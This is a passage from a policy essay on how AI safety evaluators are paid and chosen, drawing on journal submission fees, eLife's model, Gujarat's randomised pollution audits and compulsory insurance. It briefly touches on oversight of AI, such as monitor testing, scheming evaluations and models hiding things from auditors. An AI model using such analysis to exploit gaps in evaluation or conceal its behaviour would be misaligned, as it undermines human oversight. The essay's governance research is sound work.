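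A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the logs, it can report the gap. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but gives the company considerable control over the kind of evidence that embedding is supposed to provide.

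Under its terms, METR can set its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI has agreed to open up. That run is OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role look more like consulting. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

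Embedding could also deepen the dependence it is meant to overcome. A team that has spent months learning one company's tools has knowledge that is of little use elsewhere, and it loses the benefit of that work if the company ends its access. Its members eat lunch with the people whose work they are judging, some of whom may later offer them jobs. Apollo had already carried out several joint research projects with OpenAI when it arrived.

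Embedding still seems worth the risk if the terms are public. Apollo has announced how long its team will stay, how many reports it will publish and how it will handle redactions. If one of the reports never appears, people will ask why, and a company can't leave the arrangement without the public noticing. Rotating the staff, or replacing the evaluator after a fixed period, would limit the friendships, but newcomers would have to learn the systems again.

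### Contracts, penalties and legal rights

Even without embedding, it would help if every developer had to accept the same contract terms on redaction and publication, because an evaluator would not have to negotiate them while also asking for access. The AI Evaluator Forum has drafted such a standard, AEF-1, and cites the *Frontier Risk Report* as an early case of its adoption. That report also shows the limits of a standard. METR already had the right to publish without approval, but its worries about the next assessment still affected what it contested.

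An evaluator could instead penalise secrecy by assuming the worst about anything a company refuses to show. But this can make its scores less credible. Buck describes how AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, which made the score less credible to some Google DeepMind staff. If the evaluator makes its best guess instead, a company whose practices are worse than people expect does better by staying quiet. The evaluator could avoid a misleading score and still make the refusal visible by publishing both its best guess and a list of what the company refused to show.

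A legal right of access would go further, because a company could no longer withdraw when it disliked the findings. But the effect of the right depends on who holds it. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 oblige a developer to let some auditor in, but a developer that chooses its own auditor could still switch to a more accommodating one. If a regulator held the right and appointed the evaluator, as British financial regulation allows, the evaluator would not lose access over a damaging report.

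The law would still have trouble compelling candour. A company can hand over every document an evaluator requests and leave out one the evaluator didn't know to request. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors began with an employee who thought it was a good idea, and the law can't require that kind of initiative. A legal right of access would work best as a guaranteed minimum, supplemented by voluntary cooperation and protection for employees who answer an evaluator's questions honestly.

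## Charging for the review instead of the acceptance

Even with guaranteed access, auditors of frontier developers will probably have to charge somebody. The simplest way to make their fee less dangerous is to collect it whatever the verdict. A journal can do this by charging authors on submission, or when it sends the paper to reviewers, instead of on acceptance. This sets *a*, the money from a favourable verdict in the earlier inequality, to zero.

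### Splitting the author's fee

McCabe and Snyder propose an acceptance fee that covers only the cost of accepting a paper, with the rest collected at submission. In their 2004 model, the submission fee that leaves the journal's income unchanged is *α*(*P* − *c*), where *α* is the share of submissions the journal accepts, *P* is what it would otherwise charge on acceptance, and *c* is what it spends on each accepted paper.

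Suppose, with invented figures, that a journal accepts 60% of submissions, charges $2,000 for each acceptance and spends $300 on each accepted paper. It gains $1,700 by accepting a bad paper. If it instead charged $1,020 at submission and $300 at acceptance, authors would still pay an average of $1,200 per submission, but the journal would gain nothing by accepting a bad paper.

The drawback is that a rejected author now pays $1,020 and gets no publication. Authors in the model accept this because they care only about the average outcome. Real authors would probably mind more, and few journals have followed the formula. When McCabe and Snyder wrote, the PLoS journals charged $1,500 on acceptance and nothing at submission. The economics journals of the Berkeley Electronic Press came closer to the formula. They charged nothing on acceptance and $350 per submission, which authors could avoid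 by promising to referee two papers.

### Which journals can charge for submission

Submission fees are most established in economics. In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) checked the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers and found that 113 (22.6%) charged a submission fee in July 2026. The share was 68% among the top 50 journals and 2% (one journal) among the bottom 50. The median fee was $143. Fourie collected the data with AI search agents and counted 337 journals as free only because the agents found no mention of a charge, so the true share of journals with a fee could be a little higher.

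Literary magazines follow a similar pattern. Literary Hub's *The Rise of the Submission Industrial Complex* reports that 13% of the magazines tracked by one platform charge writers to submit, compared with 56% of the 100 most popular.

Fourie's model suggests why weak journals can't charge. Authors compare each journal with the next one they could try, because a rejected paper can go there. Ignoring delays, an attempt is worth *p*(*V* − *C*), where *p* is the chance of acceptance, *V* is the value to the author of publishing in this journal, and *C* is the value of going straight to the next one. (In the earlier inequality, *V* was the evaluator's future business.) Suppose publishing in a famous journal is worth $20,000 to an author, the next option is worth $10,000, and the chance of acceptance is 10%. The attempt is worth $1,000, so a $143 fee hardly matters. At an obscure journal, publication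 might be worth $2,000 and a near-identical rival $1,900. Even with a 50% chance of acceptance, the attempt is worth only $50, so the same fee would send the author to the rival.

A study of page limits by the economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna supports this explanation. As Blattman summarises it, submissions held steady when the *American Economic Review* tightened its limit, but not when the lower-ranked *Journal of the European Economic Association* did. The census can't settle the question, because other things vary with rank. Weak journals may already have enough referees. Publishers also differ, with about a third of Elsevier's journals in the census charging for submission, compared with 3% of Springer Nature's.

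Some strong journals could charge but don't. Ware (2010), in *Submission Fees*, concluded that certain publishers would benefit from the switch. Kaufman (2020), in *Is It Time to Finally Get Serious About Submission Charges*, admitted that he had wrongly predicted for years that these fees would spread. He mainly blamed editors, who like to boast of high rejection rates and would lose some of the weak papers that keep those rates high. Other obstacles were fairness to poorer authors, resistance to paying for something that used to be free, competition from free journals and the work of collecting small payments. Waivers can reduce the unfairness, and 88 journals in Fourie's census offer them to authors in low-income countries.

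Submission fees are therefore easiest to introduce at journals that already have a reputation to protect. They would do little to reform a predatory journal. If such a journal charged its $178 at submission and still accepted everything, its authors would hardly notice the difference. The journal would earn nothing extra by accepting a particular paper, but its reputation for accepting everything would keep attracting submissions.

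Submission fees discourage authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted. An author with a 1% chance of acceptance risks only time at a journal that charges on acceptance, but would have to pay a submission fee even if the paper were rejected. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, found that journal quality is highest when fees and delays are both moderate, because some authors can bear fees more easily and others can bear delays more easily.

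This doesn't necessarily reduce referees' total work. In Fourie's model, each paper is submitted 1.94 times on average if half of all rejected authors try again, up to a limit of five journals, and five times if they all do. A fee reduces the total number of referee reports only if some authors try fewer journals or switch to journals that use fewer referees. Otherwise it moves the work to another journal. A strict AI evaluator that raised its price might likewise lose developers to a cheaper, laxer one.

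### eLife gives up accepting and rejecting

eLife, a selective biology journal, changed the verdict as well as the timing of the fee. From January 2023, eLife stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after peer review. It cut its fee from $3,000 to $2,000 and began charging it when it commits to reviewing a paper. (The fee later rose to $2,500.) eLife publishes every paper it reviews, along with the reviews and a short assessment that grades the strength of the evidence from "exceptional" down to "inadequate". Authors agree to this in advance. They can reply, revise the paper or ask for factual corrections, but they can't stop a bad assessment from appearing.

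The reviewers' verdict therefore no longer affects whether eLife gets paid. But its editors still decide which submissions to review, and each one brings in a fee, so a journal that needed money could choose more. Readers have some protection because the reviewers' low grades would appear next to the weak papers.

Clarivate, which runs the index Web of Science and calculates impact factors, objected to the new model and stopped indexing new eLife papers in October 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024), the company said full coverage would mean indexing papers that eLife had graded "incomplete" or "inadequate". In November it agreed to index the rest if eLife supplied a separate feed, but Clarivate doesn't give impact factors to partially indexed journals. eLife supplied the feed, which covered about 93% of its final papers, and kept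 its model.

Submissions to eLife fell by 55%, from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025, according to Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for the journal. The number of papers sent for review fell by 41%. The timing suggests that the loss of its impact factor was the main cause. eLife received about 508 submissions a month under the new model in 2023 and 533 in 2024, but only 238 in 2025, so authors seem to have tolerated the published criticism and the earlier fee. Submissions from China fell by 80% and those from Italy by 75%, but those from Britain fell by only 18%. Rodgers and Pattinson attribute the difference to how heavily each country relies on impact factors when judging researchers.

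eLife's *Scientific Publishing* says that the grades its reviewers gave were much the same before and after the change, and that its submissions fell less than those of other journals that lost an impact factor. *Oncotarget*, for example, lost about nine-tenths of its output. But eLife reviewed 706 fewer papers in 2025 than in 2024, which at $2,500 each is up to $1.8 million in lost fees. It adjusted its budget and staffing with the help of its funders. A journal that lived on fees alone might have had to go back to accepting and rejecting papers.

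Clarivate's concern was reasonable, because readers treat a listing in its index as a sign of quality. Leaving out the weak papers addressed that concern, but the whole journal still lost its impact factor. A supporter of eLife's model, writing for cOAlition S, a group of research funders, worried that the decision penalises experiments with more transparent review. A conventional journal that publishes an equally weak paper and keeps the reviews secret can keep its impact factor, at least until someone exposes the paper. This rule discourages journals from admitting that a paper is weak. An accreditor of AI evaluators would create the same problem if it recognised only pass-or-fail certificates and penalised evaluators for publishing graded findings.

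### Flat fees and the next contract

Apollo and OpenAI already rule out payment that depends on results, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again (*rV* in the inequality). Several contract terms might reduce that incentive.

The table uses the earlier hypothetical evaluator, which has a 30% chance of losing $2 million in renewals if its report is harsh. Each row changes only one thing.

| Term added to the flat fee | Gain from leniency | Expected loss | What pays |
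|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $500,000 | Leniency, by $100,000 |
| Payment in advance | $600,000 | $500,000 | Leniency, by $100,000 |
| Next renewal three years away | $451,000 | $500,000 | Strictness, by $49,000 |
| Income cap that halves the business at risk | $300,000 | $500,000 | Strictness, by $200,000 |
| Compulsory departure after this report | $0 | $500,000 | Strictness, by $500,000 |

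Advance payment stops a developer from withholding the last instalment because it dislikes the draft. Fourie points out that a journal's fee deters authors equally whether they pay now or later, as long as they owe it regardless of the verdict, the journal can enforce it and its present value is the same. By the same reasoning, advance payment adds little for an evaluator that could enforce its contract anyway. It also doesn't affect whether the developer renews the contract.

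Multi-year contracts delay when a developer can punish the evaluator. Publishing has similar agreements, such as Imperial College London's two-year deal under which its authors pay eLife nothing per paper. The $451,000 in the table is based on the evaluator discounting future money at 10% a year. The protection fades as the renewal date approaches, so readers should be most wary of reports from a contract's final year. It also disappears if the developer can cancel early, and a longer contract gives the evaluator more to lose.

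A cap on income from any one client limits how much an evaluator loses if that client leaves. In the invented case, the evaluator earns more by being strict once the business at risk falls below about $1.67 million. But an evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least ten clients to keep each at no more than 10% of its income, and METR's pilot covered only four companies. FAR.AI can cap its total income from developers at 10% because grants supply most of the rest. A cap on each client also doesn't help much if one harsh report worries all of them.

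Mandatory rotation is the strongest of these terms in theory, because an evaluator that has to leave can't hope for renewal. Its effect depends on who has to rotate, as company auditing shows. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American audit firms have had to replace the lead partner on a public company's audit after five years, but the firm can stay, so it still wants to keep the client. European Union rules generally make listed companies change firms after ten years.

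Rotation also lets a successor examine the same systems and find what its predecessor missed. If this doubled *q*, the chance of exposure, from 5% to 10%, leniency would no longer be profitable, even if evaluators were not required to leave. In AI, successors are hard to find. Apollo specialises in scheming and SecureBio in biological risks, so neither can simply replace the other. If developers choose the next evaluator, they can also pick one that was lenient with another developer.

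### Bounties and pay for vigilance

These terms make leniency less profitable, but they don't reward an evaluator for looking hard. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models payment schemes meant to do that. In its "regulatory market", a government requires AI developers to use licensed private evaluators and adds a payment of its own.

The evaluators move first, each deciding whether to invest in good tools and staff. Investing costs 1 unit and gives an evaluator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer. Evaluators that don't invest catch nobody. Developers observe this choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. A flat payment from the government doesn't encourage investment, because if the government can't tell good evaluators from bad ones, both receive it.

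Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A bounty pays the evaluator only when it catches an unsafe developer. A "vigilant incentive" pays every evaluator, but the government takes the money back if the evaluator missed an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2 units, evaluators earn the following:

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, doesn't |
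|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

In the first row, a good evaluator deters developers from behaving unsafely. Under a bounty, it then catches nobody and loses what it invested. The vigilant incentive pays for this deterrence, so investing becomes worthwhile. In general, the payment must exceed the extra cost of good evaluation divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is the chance that a poor evaluator catches an unsafe developer. Here *p* is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough.

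Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 evaluators and 50 developers that tend to copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, evaluators learned not to invest, and developers behaved as they would have without any evaluators. Vigilant incentives led many evaluators to invest, but not all. One reason, shown in the second row of the table, is that once developers always behave safely, an evaluator earns more by neglecting its work, and unsafe behaviour can then return. Raising the payment encourages more investment but can lead evaluators to slow down developers when the risk is too small to justify it.

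Bounties also reward false alarms, as Bova and colleagues point out. Evaluators earn a bounty for an unfavourable verdict, just as publishers earn an APC for a favourable one. If every developer is behaving well, an evaluator can earn a bounty only by inventing or exaggerating a problem. In a graded report, an evaluator can exaggerate as easily as it can be lenient. A rating system that gives more trust, and so more work, to evaluators that find problems would also reward false alarms.

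Fining evaluators for false alarms can discourage them from looking for problems. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, studied a related problem in AI training, where one model checks another's answers. Suppose the checker earns 10 points for catching a bad answer and loses 2 points for each check. Checking is worthwhile until 80% of answers are good. A penalty of 5 points for each false alarm lowers that threshold to 53%, so the checker stops checking while nearly half of the answers are still bad.

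Vigilant incentives avoid rewarding false alarms, but they would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Results from competition among 50 evaluators may not apply to a market with only a handful. Evaluators may refuse to join if one honest miss could ruin them. The government also needs its own way of discovering what they missed. An experiment in Gujarat paid pollution auditors for accuracy, but remeasuring a factory's emissions is much easier than finding out whether a model was hiding something.

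A threat to take back the fee is therefore weak when exposure is unlikely. If the hypothetical evaluator charged $1 million and had a 5% chance of exposure, the threat would add $50,000 to its expected loss, half of what it gains from leniency. Doubling the chance of exposure to 10% would add $500,000 to that loss without changing the fee.

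## Taking payment and selection away from the evaluated party

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can hire a more lenient one next time, however carefully the contract sets the fee. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists stopped factories from choosing and paying the auditors for their mandatory pollution audits. The experiment provides the strongest causal evidence on the effects of such a change.

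### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical auditee-pays system. In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and then reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator bar auditors for false reports.

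The safeguards failed. Rotation prevented an auditor from keeping a factory as a long-term client, but a reputation for leniency could still win it other clients. Factories told the economists that they could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. They paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer account of the project, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business, saying they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

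To check the auditors' reports, the economists paid engineering colleges to repeat the measurements. Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of their particle readings just below the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell.

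The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists left 240 under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- a random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use;
- auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning;
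- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant. They were still not perfectly honest, placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from hiring better auditors.

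About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group. The average difference was 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the variation between factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group widened the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the economists limit the influence of these outliers.

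The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the factories that cut their pollution were the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest AI evaluations would likewise change a developer's behaviour only if a regulator or customer acted on them.

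### Which part of the reform worked

The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately, so every factory under the new rules got the whole package, and the experiment can't show which part produced the effect. The reform changed nearly every term in the earlier inequality at once. The flat fee set *a*, the gain from a favourable verdict, to zero. Random assignment cut *r*, the chance that an adverse verdict loses the auditor future business, and the repeat measurements raised *q*, the chance of exposure. The accuracy bonus also gave auditors a financial reason to report honestly.

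Some parts probably depend on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Checks would achieve less if factories could keep looking for a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the cost of measuring.

Weaker evidence suggests that two of the parts, checks and rewards, contributed to the result. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system factories if one of their readings at such a factory had recently been checked. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else may explain these changes, and nobody knows how much of the result came from changing who paid.

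Gujarat kept only some of the trial's reforms. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research centre whose economists ran the trial, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, but factories pay for the audits at a fixed price. The state's new guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work. Factories therefore pay for auditors they don't choose, an arrangement British financial regulators sometimes use too.

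In theory, Gujarat's later, cheaper version should work almost as well, because a factory that can't choose its auditor, change the fee or withhold payment has little financial power over the verdict, even though it pays for the audit. But the economists tested a central pool filled with money raised for the study. Their results therefore can't confirm that Gujarat's later version works, or show how to make companies contribute to a pool.

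India's national audit rules of 2025 are less strict about selection. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a randomised process will assign projects to auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

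Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all measuring the same pollutants. AI evaluators are few and specialised, so a random draw could easily pick one without the right expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it does with a frontier developer.

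The small number of evaluators matters less than it might seem, because an evaluator's protection comes from its verdict having no effect on whether it gets the next assignment. A random draw between two qualified evaluators achieves that as well as a draw among forty. If only one is qualified, a regulator can appoint it. A developer could still lobby over who counts as qualified, or punish an evaluator by ending its access for other research.

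### Publishing without charging authors

Publishers have several ways to run open access journals without taking money from authors. These have been in use for years, but no experiment like Gujarat's has tested how they affect review.

A diamond open access journal charges neither authors nor readers. A university, learned society or public agency pays for it, and academics often do a lot of unpaid work for it. In Latin America, public institutions have supported journals this way for decades. Diamond journals have no good way to prevent free-riding, since researchers anywhere can read and publish in a journal that one university pays for. Many survive because they are small and cheap to run, but a cut to a single budget can close one.

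A diamond journal earns nothing by accepting a paper. Each acceptance uses part of a fixed budget, so *a* is slightly negative, and the journal has a financial reason to publish too little. This doesn't ensure good review. Unpaid editors may be short of time, and a university's journal may leniently review papers by colleagues who need publications for promotion. There is no convincing evidence that diamond journals review papers better than journals that charge authors.

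SCOAP3, a particle physics consortium, began paying for open access in 2014. It operates from CERN, the European physics laboratory, and pools money from libraries, research agencies and institutes in more than 40 countries. Much of this money previously went on subscriptions. The consortium asks each country to contribute according to how many of the field's papers its researchers write. A country that declines can still use the journals, but a missing contributor is easy to spot because a few large research countries write most of the papers.

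SCOAP3 changed who pays, but publishers still earn money for each article they publish, and authors still choose where to submit. Publishers therefore still have an incentive to accept more papers, although a consortium, unlike a single author, can bargain over prices and drop a journal whose standards fall. Particle physics is also a poor place to look for an effect on review, because its researchers usually post their papers on a public server before any journal has judged them.

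Under Subscribe to Open, a model developed by the nonprofit publisher Annual Reviews, libraries keep paying for subscriptions. If enough subscribers renew each year, that year's articles become free for everyone; otherwise, only subscribers can read them. Annual Reviews started with a handful of journals in 2020 and made the 2023 volumes of all its journals free to read.

The threat to close access to the journal is meant to discourage free-riding, but it gives each library only a weak reason to pay. Suppose access is worth $3,000 to a library, the subscription costs $1,000, and there is a 5% chance that this library's cancellation would close access. Renewing then protects $150 worth of access on average, far less than the $1,000 it costs. Subscribe to Open therefore also relies on librarians' goodwill, which the publisher has to win again every year.

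In theory, Subscribe to Open has the best incentives of the three for a journal that must keep attracting readers, because libraries can cancel if the journal fills up with weak papers. But Annual Reviews mostly invites experts to write its articles, so its success is little evidence of how a journal would treat bad submissions.

### Who would control the money for AI evaluation

Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the developer, including levies, pools run by regulators, and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. These would differ in who hands out the money and who could withdraw it.

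| Source of money | Who pays | Who allocates it | Who could cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary assessment fund | Developers | An independent non-profit | Any contributing developer |
| Compulsory levy | Developers | A regulator | The legislature |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within its remit | The government |
| Enterprise customers | Businesses that use AI | The customers or their association | Each customer |

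The assessment fund proposed in Tech Policy Press resembles SCOAP3. Leading developers would each contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%. That was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company when the plan appeared in July 2025. At AVERI's budgeted cost per person, even the lower amount would employ about 20 people for a year.

The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the new fund. It would choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

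Under this plan, a developer could not reward or punish an evaluator directly, but it could leave the fund. If four developers each contributed $30 million, one that disliked a report could withdraw a quarter of the budget. The plan calls for sanctions against companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund could do little to a company that had left. Developers that never joined would also benefit from any trust the evaluations created. If developers committed their payments several years in advance, the fund and its evaluators would be less vulnerable to withdrawals.

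A levy would stop developers from leaving. Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for a much larger auditing sector. Deciding what to charge for is difficult. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme with a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers increasingly improve models by using reinforcement learning and by using more computing power when the model runs, so a fee on the initial training would miss part of the risk. A levy on capital spending would undercharge developers that rent their computers.

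A regulator's income can also create a conflict of interest. Mongabay India reports that permits are the biggest source of revenue for several of India's pollution boards, which therefore have a financial reason to grant them. A journal's acceptance fee creates the same incentive. An AI levy should be due whether or not the regulator approves a model.

Government institutes resemble diamond journals. They have no paying client to please, but each evaluation draws on a fixed budget, so they have a reason to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. A government can also keep an oversight body in place but leave it short of staff. In March 2025, 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant.

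Enterprise customers, such as banks and hospitals, benefit directly from knowing whether the models they buy are reliable. But a bank that pays for an evaluation also helps every other user of the model, so each customer would prefer that someone else paid. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this problem for producers of benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. A producer that receives only part of a test's value to society invests too little in keeping it accurate.

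The shortfall can be large. If the value of an evaluation grows with the square root of the money spent on it, a payer that receives a quarter of the benefit will spend only a sixteenth of the ideal amount. Customers could adapt the Subscribe to Open model by pledging money that is due only if enough others pledge too, but they would still care more about failures that hurt their own business than about harm to strangers. Esposito and Zhang favour public or quasi-public funding.

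### The case for compulsory insurance

Insurers that cover AI developers want strict audits, since a missed danger can cost them money. A 2026 essay in AI Frontiers from the Institute for Law and AI proposes using this incentive by requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of selecting and paying their own verifiers. Insurers would then risk their own capital on their judgement of a developer's safety. Brundage and colleagues also regard insurers as natural clients for auditors.

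Insurance might help with access too. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't open its records, and if the law requires cover, the developer can't simply go without it. A single insurer may also pay for safety work that none of its clients would fund alone. A blog post by the Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours' houses become safer too, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gets most of it.

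Some of the advocates have a commercial interest in the idea. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists its author's address at the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that helps fund AVERI, though it states that the company did not fund the research. Two of Brundage's many co-authors also work there. Their arguments may still be right, but their premises need checking.

#### Can insurers price a rare catastrophe?

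Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has produced no catastrophic claims. A clean record is weak evidence of safety when there are so few developers. If five developers each independently had a 10% chance per year of causing a disaster, there would still be a 12% chance of four years without one. An insurer would therefore have to rely on expert judgement and models of how an accident might happen.

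Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI risks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this reluctance to insurers' inability to see how clients use AI or whether their claimed safeguards exist. That report mainly concerns businesses that use AI, but a frontier developer would be easier to inspect in one respect, because an insurer could send a team to study one large client instead of thousands of small ones.

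An insurer can make audits useful without knowing the exact probability of a loss. It may be able to tell that one developer has better safeguards than another and charge that developer less, even if both premiums are wrong. But if the insurer can't judge how much a safeguard reduces the risk, it can't offer a sensible discount, and the developer has less reason to adopt the safeguard.

#### Would insurers compete by weakening audits?

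A developer would normally choose its insurer, so part of the original problem returns. An insurer could attract clients by asking fewer questions and charging less. If claims were frequent, as they are in car insurance, it would eventually lose money this way. But if a disaster is expected once in a century, a careless insurer could collect premiums for decades before a large claim arrived.

Cyber insurance gives some reason to worry. CSIS observes that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify clients' security well enough to discipline them. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article in the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership, describes a deterrent to checking. An insurer that scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing may face a negligence claim, so it may prefer not to scan.

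*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours an insurance mandate designed to address these problems. The mandate would cover catastrophic risks but not routine ones, and would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. It would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because the developer would still be assessing its own risk and covering it with its own money.

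A mutual insurer would at least give developers a reason to watch each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if frontier companies shared liability for one another's disasters, they might set one up, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. But members would have to reveal sensitive information to rivals, or to inspectors those rivals help choose. They would also share an interest in keeping bad news about the industry quiet.

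#### Does a cap on liability remove the insurer's interest?

A cap on the insurer's payout reduces its incentive to fund audits, and a low cap can remove it. Suppose an audit costs $20 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The audit is worth having for the public because it prevents an average of $50 million of damage a year. But the insurer counts only the claims it would have to pay, so with a low enough cap, the audit would cost it more than it saves.

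| Most the insurer would pay | Average claims avoided | Gain or loss from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $30 million gain |
| $4 billion | $20 million | None |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $15 million loss |

Like an evaluator, an insurer can't lose more than it owns, even if it has promised to cover more and no law caps its liability. CSIS wants the federal government to cover catastrophic losses above some level, which would make insurers more willing to enter the market but less interested in preventing the largest disasters.

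Compulsory insurance also needs strong liability rules. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American law generally holds AI developers liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. If a court would hold the developer liable in only 30% of cases, even the insurer with no cap would avoid only $15 million in claims, less than the audit costs. A law that shielded certified developers from lawsuits would give the insurer even less reason to pay for an audit.

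Catastrophe bonds could supply more money than insurers have. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would put up cash in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. Because the cash would already be set aside, the payout wouldn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But investors would want an expert assessment of the risk, and if the developer hired the expert, there would be the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings. Neither bonds nor insurance could compensate anyone after a disaster that destroyed the financial system.

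### Choosing a payer without much evidence

In their paper setting out AVERI's vision for auditing, Brundage and colleagues say that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They don't recommend any payment model, because they think the evidence on the alternatives is too limited to choose between them, and they call for more research.

Caution about changing who pays seems right. The Gujarat experiment tested one package in one industry, and although the publishing models have lasted, no one has shown that they improve review. The case for taking selection away from developers is stronger, because evaluators chosen by a client have an incentive to please it even when the fee is flat or the evaluation is unpaid. Selection is also easier to change. A regulator or an independent body could start assigning evaluators while developers went on paying a fixed price, and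 could move to a pool or levy later.

There are too few AI developers to repeat the Gujarat trial, but researchers could randomise individual evaluations. For half of them, the developer would choose the evaluator, as it does now. For the other half, an independent body would draw one from a list of qualified organisations. The same evaluators would work under both arrangements, as some of Gujarat's auditors did, so researchers could see whether they wrote harsher reports when the developer had not chosen them. A second team would have to repeat some of the tests, because harsher reports are not necessarily more accurate.

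## Blacklists of journals and their lessons for evaluators

It is easier to run a blacklist than to change who pays or chooses the evaluator. Jeffrey Beall, a Denver librarian, ran one almost alone for five years. He identified many bad journals early, but his list depended on his judgement alone and on his willingness to put up with pressure from the publishers he named.

### How Beall's list worked

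Beall began collecting names in 2008 and 2009, when new library science journals he had never heard of e-mailed him asking for papers. He recalls in *What I learned from predatory publishers* that he printed the e-mails and posted a short list online. For a time he kept a separate "Watchlist" for borderline cases, but readers treated it no differently from the main list.

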